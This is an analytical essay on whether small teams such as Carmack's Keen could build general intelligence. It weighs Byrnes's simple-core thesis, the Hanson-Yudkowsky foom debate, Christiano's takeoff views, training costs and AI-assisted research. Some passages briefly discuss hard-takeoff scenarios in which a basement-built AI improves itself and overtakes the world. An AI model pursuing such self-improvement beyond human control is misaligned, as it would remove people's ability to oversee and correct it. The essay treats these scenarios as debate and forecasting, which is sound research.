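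Byrnes sets a demanding standard for general intelligence. People who try to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control improve within hours, without anyone redesigning their brains. He expects a true AGI to pick up industrial design or robotics the same way, without a separate project by humans or machines to adapt it. His test is whether an AI can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

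Byrnes guesses that training such a system from scratch would take something like one consumer gaming GPU, and a thousand times less computing than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹. A good gaming card can sustain perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would finish in

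2.5 × 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 25 million seconds

or a little over nine months. His two figures are therefore consistent with each other.

These figures are low compared with most estimates of what the brain does. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second were probably enough to match a brain, though he considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. At 10¹⁵, twenty years of growing up would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 250 times Byrnes's figure. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the total is close to Byrnes's. A single gaming card could therefore be enough, but only if the brain does much less calculation than its number of connections suggests, or if a machine can learn from far less experience than a person gets.

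Byrnes also expects that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning an AI that is much better and faster than people at essentially everything. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on LLMs, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Keen's six researchers could do 30 person-years of work in five years.

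But the 30 person-years start only when the system first does something impressive, so they exclude the search for the core, to which, as Byrnes says, people have already devoted decades and billions of dollars. Hawkins's project has taken far more than 30 person-years without reaching that point. The estimate isn't independent evidence that the core is simple, because Byrnes bases it mainly on the view that the core is simple. Deep learning gives no precedent for so little work being enough. AlexNet was impressive in 2012, and getting from there to Astra took thousands of people more than a decade.

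Byrnes writes of the people looking for the core, "I desperately hope they continue to fail!", at least until researchers have a much better plan for making the result safe. He expects that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and that the method would spread too easily for governments to control.

### Whether LLMs lack the core

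Byrnes says that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever their developers add to them. He doesn't defend this claim in the essay, and he expected the answer to become clear quite soon. LLMs have since become much better at mathematics, using computers and learning unfamiliar games. They haven't yet passed his test of building a company unaided, so he hasn't been refuted, but his prediction looks less likely than it did in 2025.

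Attempts to replace the transformer also count against a much better algorithm being close by. Several alternatives, such as Peng's RWKV, roughly match it, but none does dramatically better, which suggests that architecture matters less than scale. Byrnes could answer that all these networks learn from text in basically the same way, so they may share a limit that a different kind of learner wouldn't have. That's fair, but it leaves the brain as almost the only evidence that something much better exists.

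It's also possible that the neocortex and a language model already do roughly the same thing, building a model of the world by predicting it, and that LLMs mainly lack what the older parts of the brain provide, such as drives and a way to choose actions. In that case AGI would be an LLM with additions, and the large laboratories would be best placed to build it.

### "Someone would have already found it"

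One objection is that somebody should have discovered a simple method by now if it were worth trillions of dollars. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier, but he lists some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, arguably the nuclear chain reaction, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more wood where the player tends to hit the ball. He adds that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

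These examples show that clever people can overlook a simple idea. They are weaker evidence that AI researchers have overlooked one, because few people were ever paid to improve the suitcase, while many thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better learning algorithms.

Byrnes's low estimate of the computing required makes the objection harder to answer, because it means more people have had the chance to find the method and have missed it. The gaming cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 could each do about 1.5 trillion operations a second at best. A hundred of them, which would have cost a university about $50,000, could have done 2.5 × 10²¹ operations in a little over six months. If Byrnes is right, ordinary laboratories have been able to afford the training for more than a decade, but nobody has known what to run.

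One can also object that nobody finds a complete method all at once. Before it works fully, it should work partly, and a partial version should beat existing systems at something and attract money. Language models developed like this, from GPT-1 to GPT-3. The chain reaction is Byrnes's best counterexample, because it has a threshold. Suppose each atom that splits causes *k* others to split, on average. Then one atom leads to a total of

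1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

which is 10 if *k* is 0.9 and 100 if *k* is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the reaction never dies out. A small improvement therefore turns a curiosity into a reactor, and intelligence might have a similar threshold.

But Enrico Fermi's team, which built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, wasn't surprised. As they added material, they measured the reaction getting stronger and could predict when it would sustain itself. Only people outside the project would have found it sudden. A small team close to the core of intelligence might likewise see clear signs before anyone else. None of the teams in this report has published anything that looks like such a sign.

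### The Riemann hypothesis

One of Byrnes's examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof, which would also bring lasting fame, but nobody had found one when Byrnes wrote in 2025. He imagined a critic replying that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions on it, as they had on AI, or that the proof must be extremely complicated. He answered both with "I dunno! Maybe!", and added that neither had to be true.

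On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the next day that the proof was correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his own checks at the University of Waterloo also found no errors.

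Alpöge brought considerable expertise to the result. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he saw how to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seemed to need the person guiding it. Quanta's first report, which Torres (2026) summarises in *No. 035*, described months of guided work.

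Alpöge also had resources that an outsider wouldn't have. He used internal models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026), and hasn't disclosed how much computing they used. The writer of the blog Grey Enlightenment (2026) reports spending $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extra usage for a much smaller result, and guesses that Alpöge's took at least 1,000 times as much computation, which would cost at least $1.3 million at the same prices. That is only a guess, but the written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, so the computing certainly cost far more than a hobbyist could afford.

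Part of Byrnes's point still holds after the proof, because a problem with a large reward went unsolved for 167 years and was then solved with little warning. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of the year. Their misplaced confidence is a reason to be less sure that no small team will suddenly find the core of intelligence.

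But events also supported the imagined critic. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased Claude tried and failed to solve the problem in August, though it raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Three months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Generations of mathematicians, working mostly alone or in small groups, had failed to solve the problem, but it was solved soon after a frontier laboratory's models were applied to it. It is therefore no longer an example of a problem that might remain unsolved despite billions of dollars of spending, although Anthropic spent most of its money on building general models and not on this problem.

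It's less clear whether the critic was right that the proof must be complicated. Number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut it to about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/200 of its original length. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, estimates that this corresponds to a little under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Jay also reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original, while the rest built the tools it needed. So far this is a long proof that needs a lot of machinery, not a simple idea that everyone had missed. But Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, and the first working version of an idea is weak evidence of how simple the idea is.

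That also applies to AGI. The first general intelligence could be a huge, untidy system from a large laboratory, and a short program that does the same thing could come later, perhaps with the first system's help. Carmack and Byrnes could then both be right that a short program exists, even if a small team didn't build the first AGI.

Byrnes considered whether LLMs might find the core themselves. He expected them to be useful research tools, no different in kind from Google or PyTorch, but said he wasn't sure he cared if he was wrong, because he was concerned with what would happen afterwards. Whether he was wrong matters a great deal to a small team, though. Claude contributed far more to the Riemann proof than Google or PyTorch does to a researcher's work. If models can do the same for learning algorithms, the laboratories with the strongest unreleased models will have an advantage in the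 search. That advantage would grow if training took little compute. If one gaming card is enough to test a candidate, Keen could test a few at a time, while OpenAI could test 100,000 at the site where it trained Astra.

Learning algorithms may be harder for AI to search for than proofs. Lean accepts or rejects a finished proof, but a promising algorithm with one part missing might look just like a useless one. Yudkowsky still expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be tested definitively, including ways to improve AI. Williams raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Even then, learning algorithms consist of mathematics and code, the subjects in which the models are strongest. Small teams can rent the public versions of those models, which is far more help than Carmack had in 2019, but the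 laboratories can use each new model first.

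## Whether progress comes from a few insights or from many people and much computing

Six clever people might build general intelligence if it takes only a handful of deep ideas, but they won't get far if it takes thousands of small improvements and enormous amounts of computing. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog they shared, and again in person in 2011. The exchanges fill most of their 700-page book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

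They used "foom" to mean the kind of hard takeoff that Hotz once expected. Yudkowsky thought that an AI built by a small group, "a brain in a box in a basement", might improve itself until it overtook the rest of the world. Carmack has never proposed anything so extreme, but his chances also depend on how far a few people can get ahead of everyone else.

### Engelbart's team

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the improved tools to make still better ones, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

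Of the people Hanson knew of, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people think, including people building more such tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. He had the right idea decades early and a skilled team to work on it, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would have saved it, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

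Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have pulled ahead, but he gave a different reason. Better software speeds up typing and editing, while most of the work of inventing something happens in the inventor's head. A team also gets most of its progress from other people. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, and its tools make it 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by

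0.01 × 50% = 0.5%

which nobody would notice. Yudkowsky thought an AI would be different because it could do the thinking itself, and could eventually do in-house what Engelbart had to get from outside.

For now, every small AI company, like Engelbart, depends on progress made almost entirely elsewhere. Keen, for example, runs PyTorch on other companies' chips and builds on decades of published research.

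### Ten insights or thousands

In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed "probably about ten more insights" as big as Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. Carmack's estimate of half a dozen is close. Yudkowsky admitted that his number was more a feeling than a calculation, and that it came from reading about what cognitive science had and hadn't explained. His main evidence was that human brains have almost the same parts as chimpanzee brains, so a small change in design must have made an enormous difference.

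Hanson thought a mind was more like New York. You could build a city in the desert with a better street plan, but few people would move there, because New York's power comes from everything already in it. He also said economists' research on technology shows that "the vast majority of innovation is lots of small gains". Locomotives, for example, got faster and more efficient in many small steps. He still thought Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of happening and was glad that somebody was working on it.

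Hanson had also listed the conditions under which one competitor gets far ahead of the others. One is "lumpy design", where a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many minor ones. Leaks shrink the lead, because rivals can copy the leader. A small team therefore does best when its problem is lumpy and its solution stays secret, but these conditions are hard to combine. Someone in the 2011 audience pointed out that one key idea leaks more easily than many small ones, and Google later published one such idea, the transformer.

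### How their predictions turned out

In 2023 a reader scored the book's predictions that could be checked by then. Yudkowsky clearly won on Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, which Hanson had thought promising. Yudkowsky was also closer to right on whether AI would arrive before computer copies of human brains.

Hanson did better on whether AI projects could share improvements. Yudkowsky had expected the projects to be too different for that, but nearly everyone now builds on the transformer. Hanson also did better on computing, since Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a person's. The reader put Hanson a little ahead overall, but admitted that the result depended on how much weight each prediction got.

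The scoring leaned towards Hanson on the number of insights because Altman had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes. Other readers disagreed. One replied that the transformer was a very simple idea, and that GPT-4 was mostly the same idea with far more computing and the engineering to make that work. He bet that a model with simple code would match GPT-4 within two or three years.

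In 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 did roughly as well as GPT-4 on many tests. Both sides of this question can cite it, because it used a fairly standard transformer but took several hundred people and 16,000 GPUs to produce. Its developers credited the improvement over earlier Llamas mainly to better data and larger scale.

Another reader suggested a thought experiment: would AI researchers in 2008 have got further with today's chips or with the transformer paper? He favoured the paper. A rough calculation supports him up to a point. The larger version of the original transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. A top graphics card in 2008 could do about a trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed, thirty cards would have needed

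2.3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (30 × 3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.6 million seconds

or about a month. A university could have afforded that, so the missing ingredient in 2008 was the idea. GPT-4, however, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a million times as many, and no idea in the transformer paper would have supplied those.

### Christiano and the Wright brothers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up a milder version of Hanson's position. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects that before anyone builds a transformative AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is already very useful. He predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, but he gives a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance.

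The two men disagreed about what to learn from the Wright brothers, who are an encouraging example for outsiders. The brothers made bicycles, paid for their own experiments, and in 1903 beat Samuel Langley, a famous scientist with $50,000 from the US War Department. Yudkowsky thought they succeeded because they discovered how to make a plane fly at all, rather than making an existing plane a bit better.

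Christiano replied that the first plane was nearly useless. It stayed up for 12 seconds, and airlines didn't have a plane that could make money from passengers alone until the DC-3 in 1936. By then an industry had been improving aircraft for decades. He also thought two brothers could build the first plane because the reward was so small that hardly anyone else was trying. When an invention is obviously worth a fortune, many people look for it and find the easy secrets early.

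Yudkowsky's counterexamples included the atomic bomb and Bitcoin, neither of which had a slightly worse version in use a year earlier. He also returned to the example of chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily have missed a simple change that would have made them much better at both. AI companies want useful systems and would already have made such a change. This seems the better argument, though it assumes that the companies can recognise the change.

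If Christiano is right, a small team could still build the equivalent of the Wright Flyer, such as Carmack's toddler-like AI, but the large laboratories would have time to copy it before it became important. Even Yudkowsky conceded that an advance may take 20 or 200 people. He doubted that a core group of researchers works well beyond about 50, which is still several times the size of Keen.

### The bitter lesson

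Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, the essay Carmack alluded to in his 2025 notes, is the best-known argument for relying on computing power instead of built-in knowledge. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sutton saw this reliance on computing power in AI's breakthroughs since the 1950s, and more clearly since 2010.

In chess, one of Sutton's examples, many researchers tried to give programs a grandmaster's understanding of the game. But Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, relied mainly on searching about 200 million positions a second. Sutton says that in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, built-in knowledge similarly helped at first but later hindered progress.

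Computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same money will buy 32 (2⁵) times as much computing at the end of a ten-year project as at the start. A method that can use the extra computing will improve as a result, while one that relies on its designers' knowledge will improve only as fast as they can add more.

Sutton helped to found Oak Lab, which plans to stay small, although his essay "The Bitter Lesson" favours methods that improve with more computing. These are consistent because the essay compares methods rather than organisations, and a method that will eventually use a million GPUs well can start on one. Sutton also doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson, since they learn mostly from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to outperform them.

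A small laboratory is at a disadvantage because showing that a method improves with more computing requires using more computing. The large laboratories have already begun to follow Sutton's advice. DeepSeek's R1 and later models like it from other laboratories learn partly from their own attempts at problems, on far more hardware than Oak Lab will have.

### What $20 million buys

The 2024 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, estimates that training the original transformer in 2017 cost about $900, while training GPT-4 cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million. Ben Cottier and colleagues calculated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

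Universities have mostly stopped competing. The next *AI Index* reported that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. This doesn't show that small teams can no longer compete, because a start-up with six employees also counts as a company.

Carmack's $20 million can be compared directly with a training run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI chooses experiments, counted an hour on an Nvidia H100, a common research GPU, as $2.50. At that price he could buy

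$20,000,000 ÷ $2.50 = 8 million GPU-hours

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the $20 million Keen raised would buy 8 million GPU-hours, which 100,000 GPUs would use in 80 hours. If Astra's run took 90 days, which is only a guess, it would have cost at least $540 million at that price, or 27 times what Keen raised.

Keen also has to pay people. Jaffe and Sherburn valued an expert's time at $119 an hour. Six researchers working 2,000 hours a year at that rate would cost about $14.3 million over the ten years Carmack planned for. The remaining $5.7 million would buy 2.3 million GPU-hours, enough to run 26 GPUs continuously for the decade.

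Twenty-six GPUs are too few to train a rival to Astra, but they are enough to run about 57,000 research experiments of 40 hours each. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and estimates the computing used to develop each one. Someone with only eight H100s, which cost about $175,000 a year to rent continuously, could still have developed half of them.

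This supports Carmack's modest hope of contributing a component. But the 36 innovations are all ones that worked, and anyone looking for the next one also needs computing for the attempts that fail. Barnett also found that among the innovations that needed a lot of computing, the amount needed was doubling every year.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The people who develop a new method don't always benefit much from it, even if developing it was cheap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed.

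The improvements were surprisingly small. Together, including the switch to the transformer, they reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with the earlier long short-term memory networks. Multiplying their separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to a typical notable model of 2023 gave the following savings:

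352 (the transformer) × 3.7 (balancing model size and data) × 2.6 (the rest) ≈ 3,400

The second number comes from a 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too big for the amount of training text. Those two changes account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were therefore both partly right. Most of the progress came from very few insights, as Yudkowsky expected, but nobody could get their full benefit without a lot of computing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have. For the smallest training runs they considered, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold, less than hardware did over a similar period.

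The "small" run in the calculation for 2023 is very small, though, at 1.3 × 10²² operations. An H100 at 40% of its top speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run would take about 9,000 hours on one H100 and cost about $23,000, which Keen could easily afford. Keen can get nearly all the benefit of the transformer, but it may miss the next discovery if that one helps only at Astra's scale.

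A small team might even make such a discovery and throw it away because it looked unimpressive on 26 GPUs. The team would have some chance of spotting a method worth scaling if it measured how fast the method's advantage grows with model size, and not just how big the advantage is. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's lead widening from one size to the next in models with no more than 29 million parameters, though it helped that they already knew which method would win. Their figures for large models are extrapolations, and would shrink if someone found a better way to train the older networks.

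The pattern may also reflect where people have looked more than how algorithms behave in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. If so, there could be methods that work well at small scale but that few people have looked for. Keen and Oak Lab are both looking for such methods, since each wants a program that learns quickly from a single stream of experience.

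### AI that chooses experiments

Small teams can now rent AI help of a kind that Engelbart only imagined. Jaffe and Sherburn used eight new research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, to test whether AI models could choose experiments as well as people. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts, from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, worked under the same conditions.

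The score compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the best expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

Keen can afford experiments of about this size. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, and an expert's cost $9,123. With $20 million, Keen could pay for about 2,200 attempts by experts or 71,000 by Opus 5.5.

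Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was missing from the published literature. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined several. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so 40 hours on one GPU may be a poor test of invention. But Carmack thinks AGI needs half a dozen new insights, and these results don't show that a model can supply one.

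The problems also had clear scores that could be obtained quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though this could be chance because the sample was so small. Carmack's proposed sequence of eight games would give Keen a clear score to aim at, which is another reason to finish it.

Models seem weaker at deciding what to work on. In August 2026, Anthropic asked them to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Its Fable 5 model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong and colleagues had models read research published up to 2025 and propose what to do next. The proposals matched the broad directions researchers took in 2026 but matched their concrete approaches much less closely.

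Even the successful part of that result is a reason for caution for Carmack, who wants to avoid groupthink. If he follows a model's predictions of where the field is heading, he will tend to go in the same direction as everyone else.

Keen's rivals can use AI's help too. If AI makes every researcher in the world twice as productive, Keen is more likely to find something useful, but no more likely to find it first. Its relative position could even get worse if AI does more of the research, because computing would then matter more compared with people. OpenAI has several hundred times as many employees as Keen had researchers, but a rival with 100,000 GPUs has nearly 4,000 times as many as Keen's 26.

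Small teams do at least have access to very good models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone could download in early December, was about three months behind the best public models. A team can retrain such a model and examine its internals, as the ARC Prize entrants did with earlier ones, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars to create it.

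But the laboratories' unreleased models give them a head start. If the trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's test continued, a three-month lead would make a laboratory's AI about twice as efficient at choosing experiments, and a six-month lead would make it about four times as efficient. A large company can waste that advantage through bureaucracy or by keeping its best people busy with products, but it's still a lot for a small team to overcome.

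### Small laboratories run by insiders

Several leading researchers have recently bet large sums that a small team can succeed. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. Gross had co-led Keen's funding round two years earlier. Safe Superintelligence had about 20 employees in early 2025 and had raised $3 billion by the end of that year, 150 times as much as Keen. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

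Sutskever explained his reasoning on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. He thought that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been about making models bigger, and that ideas were now scarce again. He pointed out that AlexNet had needed two GPUs and that none of the experiments in the transformer paper had used more than 64. He also argued that the large laboratories spend much of their computing on serving customers, so his company was not as far behind in research as it looked.

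Both of his examples are breakthroughs by small teams. Sutskever built AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky and their professor, Geoffrey Hinton. But all three were specialists, and within months they had sold their company to Google, which had far more computers. Safe Superintelligence has enough money to avoid such a sale for some time, though even $3 billion would pay for only five or six runs like Astra's at the price estimated above. When Sutskever gave the interview, Safe Superintelligence had not released a model.

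Ineffable Intelligence is closer to Keen in its aims. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo and was once Sutton's doctoral student, founded it to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human text. It raised about $1 billion in 2026, fifty times Keen's funding, to pursue much the same central idea.

These companies make it possible to separate the effect of a team's size from that of its founder's background, which the outsiders' record alone can't do. If Ineffable succeeded where Keen failed, a small team with this approach would have been enough, given the right expertise or money. Oak Lab, which has the expertise but plans to start with only a handful of people, could help show whether expertise or money mattered. If all of them failed, the most likely explanation would be that the approach was wrong or needed more people, and that Carmack's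 lack of a research career mattered little.
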